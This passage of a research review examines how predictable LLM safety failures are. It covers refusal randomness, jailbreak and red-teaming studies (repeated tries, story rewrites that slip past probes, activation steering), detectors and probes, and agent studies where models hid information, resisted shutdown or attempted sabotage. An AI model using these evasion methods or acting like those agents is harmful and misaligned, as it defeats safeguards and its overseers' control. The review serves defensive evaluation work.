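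The first set had 1,024 instructions, all built from one template that told the model to pay attention to some combination of ten kinds of error. The correlation was highest for close neighbours and faded smoothly with distance, as in a smooth landscape. The second set had 1,000 instructions from a search that rewards prompts for being unlike earlier ones. Its correlation was low at short distances, peaked at a cosine distance of about 0.3 and then fell. Hintze concludes that this second landscape is rugged and that small changes in wording have unpredictable effects.

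The low correlation at short distances may reflect how the scores were grouped rather than abrupt changes. The scores in the second set fell into several separate groups. If most close pairs came from a group whose members all scored about 0.1, the differences within the group would be mostly noise and the correlation would be near zero, even though each prompt's score would be an excellent prediction of its neighbour's. A variogram would reveal this because it measures the size of the differences. Similarly, *SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts automatically, avoids estimating autocorrelation directly because the estimates are misleading when prompts cluster by strategy and each strategy has its own typical score.

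Hintze also simulated people improving a prompt in small steps. Starting from each of the 50 worst prompts in each set, he moved at random to other prompts in the set within a maximum distance and recorded the best score he found. In the first set, steps of at most 0.063 were enough to raise accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. In the second, accuracy stayed at about 0.086 until the maximum step reached 0.4 to 0.5, then jumped to about 0.54. But no two prompts in the second set were closer than 0.102, so a walk with shorter steps could not leave its starting point. Longer steps also bring more prompts within reach, which raises the best score found regardless of how rugged the landscape is. The results therefore depend on how sparsely the search had sampled the landscape as well as on its ruggedness.

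The variograms in *SAGE* are more reliable, though they cover only 58 to 96 prompts per task, all from the search's pool of top candidates. The fitted range, which describes how far the correlation extends, was 0.66 in cosine distance on one task and 0.17 to 0.18 on the other two. A short range differs from scatter because nearby prompts still help to predict each other, but a tester needs many more prompts, especially in a space with many dimensions. These results suggest that a length scale measured on one task may be badly wrong for another.

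### Refusals that change between samples

Larsen found that 18 to 28% of harmful prompts changed label when the same prompt was repeated. The landscape can't explain these changes because the prompt stayed the same, so they are mostly due to random sampling. They were also more common at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1.

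The judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels, more often with some models than others. Among prompts that drew exactly the same response five times at temperature 0, the labels differed for 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 with Llama. Counting partial answers as refusals cut the average share of prompts with a label change from 24.9% to 11.4%, so many of the changes were between refusing and partly complying.

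Instability is partly predictable. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A logistic regression on eight simple features, such as the number of words and of alarming terms, predicted instability with an AUROC of 0.73. It may have learned mainly to recognise copyright requests, though that would still be a pattern. The underlying failure probabilities seem to vary with the topic, even though individual verdicts look scattered.

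Despite this regularity, an attacker can still exploit the randomness by repeating a prompt. Of the prompts that drew at least one fully compliant response in 20 tries, half should need no more than about two tries on average to draw one.

### Harm within a fixed distance

Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, studied how much harmful behaviour can be found close to a given prompt. They trained a program to shift a prompt's embedding by up to a fixed amount, turned the result back into text and used a classifier to judge whether the model's response was toxic. The table gives the share of toxic responses from three older models when the program started from prompts that people had written for red teaming.

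| Permitted shift | GPT2-alpaca | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.4% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 43.2% | 3.4% |

The models' responses involved no random sampling, so these are differences in behaviour. The rates rise with distance, but that alone doesn't distinguish compact failure regions from isolated failures, since a larger neighbourhood contains more of either. An average over many prompts also can't show whether behaviour changes gradually around every prompt or abruptly around some.

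The program had not seen the test prompts in training, and it made one change to each without first trying variants of it on the model. If failures were isolated and unrelated, what the program had learned from other prompts should have helped little. Its success suggests that similar changes cause failures for many prompts, at least on the two weaker models.

The regularity may be simple, though. As with BlenderBot, a rating of how offensive the prompt is might predict much of the increase. The larger shifts also changed the subject. At a shift of 2, only 39 to 64% of the toxic responses that Nöther and colleagues checked were still related to the original prompt.

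The study also doesn't cover very small edits, where abrupt changes would be easiest to see. If embeddings have length 1, a shift of 0.1 should keep the cosine similarity to the original above 0.99, but the prompts at that setting averaged only 0.86 to 0.89. Most of the change probably came from turning the embedding back into text.

People who write jailbreaks by hand report sharper changes. One practitioner with several years' experience describes attacks that don't work at all, start working after a few adjustments, and stop working after one more small edit. In this account, the more robust the model, the narrower the range of wordings that work. Without counts or repeated samples, we can't tell whether the edits or chance caused these changes. If a prompt succeeds 20% of the time, for example, the next try after a success has an 80% chance of failing even if the edit made in between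 has no effect, and the practitioner will blame that edit.

The observation about robust models is still plausible. Developers are likely to find and fix broad failure regions first, because random tests hit them more often, so the remaining failures may lie in narrow regions. Results from small, poorly defended models would then overstate how well surrogates work on a frontier model.

### Agents and the details of a scenario

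Researchers have found that AI agents, which take actions over many steps, sometimes conceal information or resist shutdown. These results often depend on how the researchers set up the scenario. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured this dependence in *Propensity Inference* (2026), using 11 scenarios in which an agent could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied 12 details of the scenarios independently and at random, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

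They then fitted a logistic regression, in which each detail multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by some factor. The four details with the largest effects were:

- whether the agent had a stated goal,
- whether its goals conflicted with those of the people around it,
- whether its instructions discouraged actions that people wouldn't approve of,
- whether its instructions told it to act independently or to consult people.

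The other details, including the date of the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text, had smaller effects.

The same detail can change the failure rate by very different amounts in different scenarios, even when the rate varies smoothly with the scenario's features. Doubling the odds of failure raises a rate of 1% to 2%, but a rate of 33% to 50%. Three details that each double the odds raise 1% to 7.5%, and 33% to 80%. A feature map that recorded only the agent's task would omit these details, so the apparent jumps would come from missing features that a tester can identify by reading the scenario.

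Järviniemi and colleagues also explain why dramatic demonstrations exaggerate how much a detail matters. Their first scenarios typically produced no misbehaviour, so they modified them until some appeared. If a researcher adjusts a scenario until the agent misbehaves and then removes a detail, such as the threat to replace the agent, misbehaviour will probably become rarer whatever the threat's real effect, because the researcher selected that exact version for its high rate of misbehaviour. To limit this problem, they tested each modification on random combinations of the details instead of on one promising version.

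At Google DeepMind, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues gave Gemini models coding tasks that offered chances to scheme, set in the company's own research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to act as agents or gave them a hidden goal. Here too, a tester can see the change in the prompt. But in both studies the researchers chose which details to vary, and a surrogate can't account for a detail that nobody thought to record.

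### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Random sampling might become a bigger obstacle as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on each question into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, as when a model picks the same wrong option every time, and variance is the part that changes between tries. The paper calls variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 if the errors are perfectly consistent and 1 if they are entirely inconsistent.

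Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, in every setting Hägele and colleagues tested, including science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. When a model reasoned for longer than its own median on a question, its errors were also less consistent, though its accuracy was about the same. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, a trend that Hägele and colleagues describe as noisy.

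Applied to harmful responses, the split shows how individual failures can become unpredictable while the average stays put. Score a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. A prompt with failure probability p then has an average squared error of p, which splits into p² (bias²) and p(1 − p) (variance). Let r be the average failure rate and I the error-incoherence over all prompts. With one response per prompt, the noise ceiling is

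(1 − I − r) / (1 − r)

of the variance in the results. The table shows what this means for a model that fails 10% of the time. The last column gives the standard deviation of the measured failure rate when a tester runs the same 1,000 prompts again.

| Error-incoherence | Variance a perfect surrogate explains | Variation in the average between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 0.3 points |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.7 points |
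| 0.9 | 0% | 0.9 points |

In the last row, every prompt fails 10% of the time, so an auditor can measure the failure rate to within about a percentage point but can't predict which responses will be harmful. Fixing particular prompts would accomplish little. A user who repeats any request 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

It is uncertain whether harmful responses are changing in this way. Refusing a plainly harmful request is probably an easy task for a strong model, and on easy tasks larger models made more consistent errors. Borderline requests and long agent tasks are more like the hard questions. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently in nearly every sample. But the models they tested are from 2025, and today's best models are much stronger.

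Some of the measured inconsistency may also be predictable. For two of the benchmarks, each try used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance comes from changes in the prompt as well as random sampling. A surrogate that received the full prompt could in principle learn the effect of those changes.

Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number and leaves the bias unchanged. Larsen similarly recommends deciding whether to refuse by a vote among several responses when the stakes are high. But voting also makes the model's behaviour change more sharply between similar requests. If a model complies with one harmful request 40% of the time and a similar one 60% of the time, following the majority of 25 votes changes those rates to about 15% and 85%. The model's behaviour on each request becomes more consistent, but the gap between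 the two requests grows from 20 points to about 70.

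## Predicting failures under new attacks and on new models

Even in a perfectly smooth landscape, testing a prompt gives information only about prompts near it. We can use this information to interpolate between tested prompts, but anticipating failures for an attack family, model or setting that the tests left out requires extrapolation. This depends on the fourth premise, that the pattern carries over.

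A new attack can produce prompts in a part of the feature space that contains no tests. A Gaussian process's predictions there at least come with high uncertainty, whereas nearest neighbours gives no indication that its predictions are less reliable.

Prediction errors are harder to guard against on a new model, because the prompts keep their positions while their failure probabilities change. A Gaussian process computes its uncertainty from the positions of the tested prompts, so its uncertainty stays the same even if the new model responds differently to every prompt. A new setting, such as access to a user's email, can change the failure probability through a factor that the feature map doesn't record.

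A better feature map can turn some extrapolation into interpolation. In a typical text embedding, a harmful request written in cipher probably lies far from the same request in plain English. But if the tested model can decode the cipher, its internal state may be similar after reading either version. A surrogate that used this internal state as its features would then have relevant plain-English tests close to the cipher request.

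### Features from inside the model

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Computing activations takes one pass over the prompt, with no response to generate or judge. Because activations come from the tested model, they should reflect differences that affect its behaviour, which a separate embedding model might miss. But using them requires access to the model's internals, which most outside auditors of commercial models don't have.

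Some early results suggested that the landscape might be very simple in these terms. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. The result is a vector r, the "refusal direction". To remove it, they replaced every activation vector x with

x − (x · r̂) r̂,

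where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. They tried this on 100 harmful instructions that chat models normally refuse nearly every time. Without the refusal direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe responses. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

If a prompt's position along r alone determined whether the model refused, a surrogate would need only one feature. By the minimax rate, halving its error would then take 8 times as much data, compared with 4,096 times as much with ten features.

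Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that cones of directions can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions differ. Those for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for refusals of vague or impossible requests. But steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, so the kinds of refusal seem to share a core.

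*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal in a model's activations. Under some jailbreaks, the model no longer refuses a request even though its activations still represent the request as harmful. A probe for harmfulness would flag such a prompt but wouldn't predict whether the model will answer it.

These experiments all change the model's activations and show that certain directions can control refusal, but a new attack might work by changing something else. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, however, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found evidence that different kinds of jailbreak work in a similar way, by weakening the model's internal signal that a request is harmful. If that holds generally, a probe trained on old attacks should also work on new ones.

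### Attack methods held out of training

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300; the extra 300 may be the plain requests. They ran the attempts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and a classifier judged whether each response fulfilled the harmful request. They then trained probes to predict the classifier's verdict from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

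The table shows the probes' accuracy on methods in the training data, and their average accuracy when Kirch and colleagues held out the most successful methods one at a time.

| Model | Known methods | Held-out, linear probe | Held-out, small transformer | Held-out, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70% or more | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
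| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70% or more | 41% | 48% | 51% |

The first column probably overstates what the probes learned about individual prompts. Kirch and colleagues split the attempts at random, so every method appears in both the training and the test data. A probe can therefore do well by recognising the method and predicting its usual success rate, which varies widely between methods. On Ministral, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%.

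On held-out attack methods, the probes for Llama 3.2 3B appear to do worse than a rule that always predicts a refusal. Each held-out set seems to contain all 300 attempts with one method, and even the best method succeeded only 14% of the time, so the rule would have been right at least 86% of the time. The probes were right 55 to 64% of the time. They were trained on data in which half the attacks succeeded, and they evidently predicted far too many successes. The better scores on Ministral, which has had no explicit safety training, may partly reflect how often attacks on it succeed.

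Luo and colleagues' outcome predictor may have done much better on held-out attack families because it was scored on ranking rather than on accuracy at a fixed threshold. But that result comes from a few successful attacks on one model, so it can't outweigh the poor results on five models. A probe might still help a tester choose which prompts of a new kind to try first, but its probabilities for a new attack are not reliable.

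Although the probes are a poor guide to whether an unfamiliar attack will succeed, what they learned can affect whether a model complies. When Kirch and colleagues shifted the models' activations in the direction that a neural-network probe associated with success, the average rate of compliance with 100 plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Shifting the activations the other way lowered the rate to 4.8%.

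### Probes that learn a benchmark's phrasing

Most other studies test the easier task of recognising a harmful request or an attack, whether or not the model would comply. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open models, each time using one set of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of new prompts from the same two sets, but recognised only between 0 and 43% of the harmful requests from two other sets.

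A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this, because one probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged a larger share of the requests in an unfamiliar harmless set (5.4%) than in an unfamiliar harmful set (0.5%).

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the requests but keep the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% as harmless. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of the harmful benchmarks. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84 to 100% accurate on the original sets, nearly as accurate as the probes.

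Training on only two datasets encourages this shortcut. More varied training data helps, but Fomin found that even with many training datasets, the AUROC on unseen datasets was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation, depending on the model. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential internal features were useful only when particular datasets were in the training data.

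Changing what the probe reads can help too. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. On datasets held out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. The labels "A" and "B", with no explanation, worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". On Gemma, the direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts had differed between datasets, and the instruction made these directions line up. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

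None of these studies compares activations with text embeddings on the same failures, so it is still unclear whether activations give a smoother failure landscape. The direct test would be to plot a variogram of failure rates for each feature map on the same prompts and see which predicts further. Fomin did find that activation probes recognised some attacks, mainly those on agents, better than text-only classifiers.

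### What counts as a new attack

How well detectors work on new attacks depends a great deal on how new the attacks are. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) arranged 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries by date, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When it was retrained every week on its own labels, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless queries. This was as good as retraining on human labels.

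The way Piet and colleagues built the dataset probably makes the change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates, each paired with many harmful requests. They sampled the templates according to the votes each had received on a website where people shared jailbreaks, so popular ones appear repeatedly. Most of the jailbreaks in a given week may therefore have used a template already in the training data.

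Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on two families of computer-generated attacks that were absent from the dataset. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks in one family and 14% in the other. A second method replaces the harmful request in a suspicious prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 51% and 79%, but it missed 4.1% of the ordinary jailbreaks, far more than the detector did. Querying the model a few times therefore identified unfamiliar attacks much better than training a detector on old ones, although it measures an attack's effect instead of predicting it.

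A probe can catch some kinds of attack that were absent from its training data and still miss others. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, leaving jailbreaks out of the training data. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of plain requests, 2.4% of requests combined with known jailbreaks, and 42.5% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Many known jailbreaks leave the request intact and add text around it, whereas a story can hide it. Requests combined with known jailbreaks are probably still close to the training data in activation space, even though the text looks very different.

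The probe's 42.5% may understate the problem, because Gemini wrote each story in a single attempt. An attacker who could see how the probe classified each attempt might do better. However, Kramár and colleagues tried a more elaborate method that revised its prompts after feedback, and it wasn't significantly better than the simple one.

### Old techniques in new combinations

New attacks would be easier to anticipate if they mostly recombined old techniques. Suppose attackers have 20 techniques and use them two at a time, giving 190 pairs. If each technique multiplies the odds of a failure by a fixed factor, a surrogate with one coefficient per technique and a constant could predict all 190 pairs from tests of single techniques. An attack could then be far from every tested prompt in a text embedding and still be a simple combination of features the surrogate has learned.

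Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, provide some indirect evidence. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, used a language model to generate up to 1,000 variations on each, and trained an input classifier on the examples and variations to block attacks. Attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. Averaged over both kinds of attack, the success rate was about 12% when the classifier trained on the original examples alone and 1.3% when it also trained on the variations.

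The unseen variants all modified one of the six known strategies, and at least two also borrowed from another of the six. One added misspellings and random characters, which another strategy already used. Another put the prompts of a gradual, multi-turn attack into code, and encoded requests were also among the six. Other variants only extended a strategy, for instance by including more examples in the prompt. Success on the two that borrowed would support the idea that defences can handle new combinations, but the 15-fold reduction is an average over all six strategies.

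Peng and colleagues also tried logistic regression on text embeddings, a method similar to the surrogates in earlier sections. It lost more of its effectiveness on the unseen variants than a fine-tuned language model did. This is modest evidence that ordinary text embeddings don't represent techniques well enough to extrapolate from them.

Even with a perfect list of known techniques, a predictor has no coefficient for one that nobody has used. The computer-generated attacks that Piet and colleagues' detector missed are probably an example, since the detector was trained on jailbreaks written by people.

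### Carrying results over to a new model

ProEval's prior helps only if the earlier models behind it fail on much the same questions as the new one. Huang and colleagues found that badly matched models could increase the error of the estimate by up to 100 times, an effect known as negative transfer. When Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each used to predict the other, the error was below 0.01. When the earlier model was Gemma 3 12B, the error exceeded 0.10. A bad match can be worse than using no earlier model at all, since randomly sampling 1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems gave an average error of 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

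One model's failures don't always predict those of another model from the same developer. Predictions based on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and stronger Google model, were also poor, with an error above 0.07. Those based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, were about as bad.

Huang and colleagues therefore choose earlier models that behave like the target. They cluster all the models by their results on reference benchmarks and use only those in the target's cluster. If that cluster has fewer than three models, ProEval gives no estimate. This rule is sensible, but it means ProEval is most likely to give no estimate when the target behaves unlike its predecessors, which is when a tester would most want one.

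The rule also needs results from the target model, so when there are none, Huang and colleagues skip the selection and use every model they have. They tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the error was lower than with random sampling on all nine datasets. On StrategyQA, for example, it was 0.011 instead of 0.062.

That is a good result, but the collection also included stronger models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and weaker ones, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Predicting failures for a model in the middle of that range is a kind of interpolation. To test whether the method works for a model stronger than any it has learned from, a tester would have to train it only on models released before the target.

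When its features are earlier models' scores, ProEval can't predict a failure that none of those models had. Suppose they all answered a question correctly, which gives each a score of 0. The prior mean for that question is then 0, and so is the question's kernel value with every question, including itself, because a score that never varies has no covariance with anything. The surrogate therefore predicts with certainty that the new model will answer correctly, and no other test result can change this prediction. The acquisition rule selects uncertain questions, so it never selects this one. Text embeddings avoid the problem but are less accurate.

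These results concern wrong answers and mislabelled content. For harmful responses, there is less reason to expect the pattern to carry over. Llama-3-8B and GPT-5-Mini had completely different failure maps. Kirch and colleagues attacked five models, and four different methods had the highest success rate on at least one of them. The same method worked best on Qwen and Llama 3.2 3B, but it succeeded more than 60% of the time on Qwen and only 14% of the time on Llama. Results from one model may therefore help a tester decide which attacks to try on another, but they are a poor guide to how often those attacks will work.

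### Longer inputs and agents

A detector can also stop working when only the text around a request changes. Kramár and colleagues put requests for help with cyberattacks into prompts full of computer code, most of them close to a million tokens long. The table gives the share of attacks that three detectors missed. None of them had trained on long prompts containing attacks.

| Kind of attack | Probe that averages over all tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
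|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompt | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns of conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The simplest probe misses nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. The selected probe scores ten tokens at a time and uses the highest score, so harmless text elsewhere doesn't dilute the request. Training a probe on long prompts gives a similar result but takes 22 times the resources.

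They could design this solution because they knew what would change. Conversations were harder for the two probes, even though both had trained on some. In conversational attacks, the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns, and a ten-token window is too short to cover them.

With agents, the features that matter may lie outside the user's request, as Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios showed. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. Fomin notes that recognising some of these attacks requires descriptions of the agent's tools, which two widely used detectors can't take in because they accept only plain text.

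Even the best token position for a probe depends on the dataset. Fomin compared activations at the end of the user's message with activations a few tokens later, just before the model's response. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, the earlier position gave 71% accuracy and the later one 29%. On a set of directly harmful requests, the later position was better, with 65% against 43%. A tester who chose the position using the harmful requests would have chosen the worse one for the emails.

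## What predictability would allow in anticipating unseen failures

When a surrogate doesn't carry over to a new attack or model, testers can no longer use it to tell which prompts will fail. They may still be able to forecast how often failures will occur, or to name a failure rate that the model probably doesn't exceed. Anticipating failures can therefore mean three things:

- Location: which untested prompts will fail.
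- Frequency: how often failures will occur, or how risky the worst prompt will be.
- An upper limit: a failure rate that the true one doesn't exceed, at a stated level of confidence.

A tester can have each of these without the other two. Broadwater and Broadwater's short run measured Qwen's overall failure rate almost exactly, yet missed about half of the prompts that can fail. A tester may know that a model is weak on requests for copyrighted text, as in Larsen's data, without knowing how often users make such requests. A tester who runs 520 random prompts and sees no failures can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but hasn't located any failures and doesn't know how far below the limit the true rate is.

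### How much a ranking leaves behind

Suppose 5,000 prompts have each produced a few harmless responses, and 800 of them (16%, close to Qwen's share) are hidden failures. A tester can sample more responses for only 500 of these prompts. Choosing the 500 at random would find about 80 hidden failures. Choosing the 500 ranked highest by a surrogate with a lift of 2.5 would find 200, because 40% of those prompts are hidden failures. The other 600 hidden failures would remain among the 4,500 prompts not chosen.

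Suppose each hidden failure produces a harmful response 1% of the time, and people send these prompts a million times a day in total, each equally often. Users would then receive 1,600 harmful responses a day. Repairing the 80 failures found by random testing would reduce this to 1,440, while repairing the 200 found with the surrogate would reduce it to 1,200. The gain from using the surrogate would be larger if its top-ranked prompts also failed more often than the rest.

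### What each landscape justifies

In a smooth landscape, testers can space their prompts roughly one length scale apart and add more where the surrogate's prediction is close to the threshold. A single failure justifies repairing the region around it, for instance by training the model to refuse varied requests from that region. The training should include harmless requests from nearby, or the model may learn to refuse those too. After an update, developers usually run a regression check, repeating earlier tests to see whether old failures have returned. A modest set of well-spaced prompts is enough for this check, because a change at one indicates a change around it. This works only if the developers haven't trained the model on those prompts.

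If failures occur in separate patches of similar prompts, a harmless response shows that nearby prompts are safe only up to the edge of the nearest patch, and testers usually don't know where that edge is. They should therefore spend some of their budget finding the edges of known patches and some looking for new ones. A 95% chance of hitting a patch that covers 1% of prompts takes 299 random tests, and one that covers 0.01% takes about 30,000. Repairing one patch is no evidence that the others are fixed. A regression check needs prompts from inside and just outside every known patch, because retraining can move the edges, and new random prompts in case it has created another patch.

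If failures are scattered across prompts, fixing them one at a time achieves almost nothing, because users will rarely send exactly those prompts. Developers need measures that apply to all prompts, such as broader safety training or a filter that checks every response. Retesting prompts that failed before shows only how the model handles those prompts, so a useful regression check compares the overall failure rate on new random samples. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.5% requires about 7,700 prompts before the update and as many after it.

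Regression checks also need repeated samples in every landscape. If a repair does nothing for a prompt that fails 5% of the time, it takes 59 new responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt for benchmarks and ten for deployment decisions, based on how often a small sample agrees with the majority verdict. Those numbers are too small for rare failures, because the majority verdict for a prompt that fails 5% of the time is "harmless", and a small sample can agree with it without containing a failure.

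### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast frequency from the riskiest prompts in a small sample. They estimate the failure probability p of each prompt and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. For the highest scores, they assume a straight line,

log(1/n) = a·Q(n) + b, so that Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

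Their printed solution has the wrong sign on b. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, calculate Q(n) for the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives such a line.

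Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If the trend continues, the failure probability will be 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000, 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst in a million. A thousand prompts that almost never fail can thus be evidence that some prompt in a larger deployment will fail fairly often.

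Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For most tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

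The advantage was larger when they forecast how many queries would exceed a risk threshold that almost none had exceeded in testing. The Gumbel forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, and the normal distribution forecasts by a factor of thousands. In a smaller test, they sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5. They correctly predicted whether its failure probability would exceed one half 75% of the time.

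They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model gives a single response to each of n prompts. This chance can be high even if no prompt is especially risky. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The forecasting method uses only a sorted list of failure probabilities, so shuffling them among the prompts would not change the forecast. It works equally well whether the probabilities vary smoothly or erratically across similar prompts, but a developer can't use it to find which prompt to fix.

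The forecast requires the distribution of scores to have a regular tail. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a technique that makes the model fail 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the technique. The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model, which would break this assumption.

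### How success grows with repeated tries

An attacker can also try one request many times, as Best-of-N does with random variations. If each try at a request produces a failure with probability p, the share of requests that have still not produced a failure after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests. That average depends on how unevenly p is spread across requests, as two invented models show.

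| Tries | No failure yet, if every request fails 1% of the time | No failure yet, if half fail 10% of the time and half 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 67% |
| 100 | 37% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 18% |

The even model looks safer after 10 tries but is far weaker after 1,000. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a more detailed model, in which an uneven defence resists long attacks better than an even one but resists short attacks less well.

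Rankings of attacks based on one try can therefore be wrong. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues assume that p, the probability that a request produces a failure on a single try, follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests with no failure after N tries then shrinks as a power law, N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a p near zero. If 40% of requests have produced no failure after 100 tries and α is 0.3, then 40% × 10^(−0.3), or about 20%, will have produced none after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the attack's success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points,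 compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They caution that the fitted numbers apply only to the chosen requests and attack.

In June 2026, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, described when the decline becomes faster. In their formula, the share remaining after k tries is proportional to

k^(−ν) · e^(−μk).

If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is 0 and only the power law remains, so the decline is slow. If even the safest request has a minimum failure probability above 0, μ is positive and the exponential factor soon dominates, so the decline is fast. In tests, the decline was slow for plain requests, but adding attack text to requests sent to weaker models made it fast. For a stronger GPT model, the decline stayed slow even under attack.

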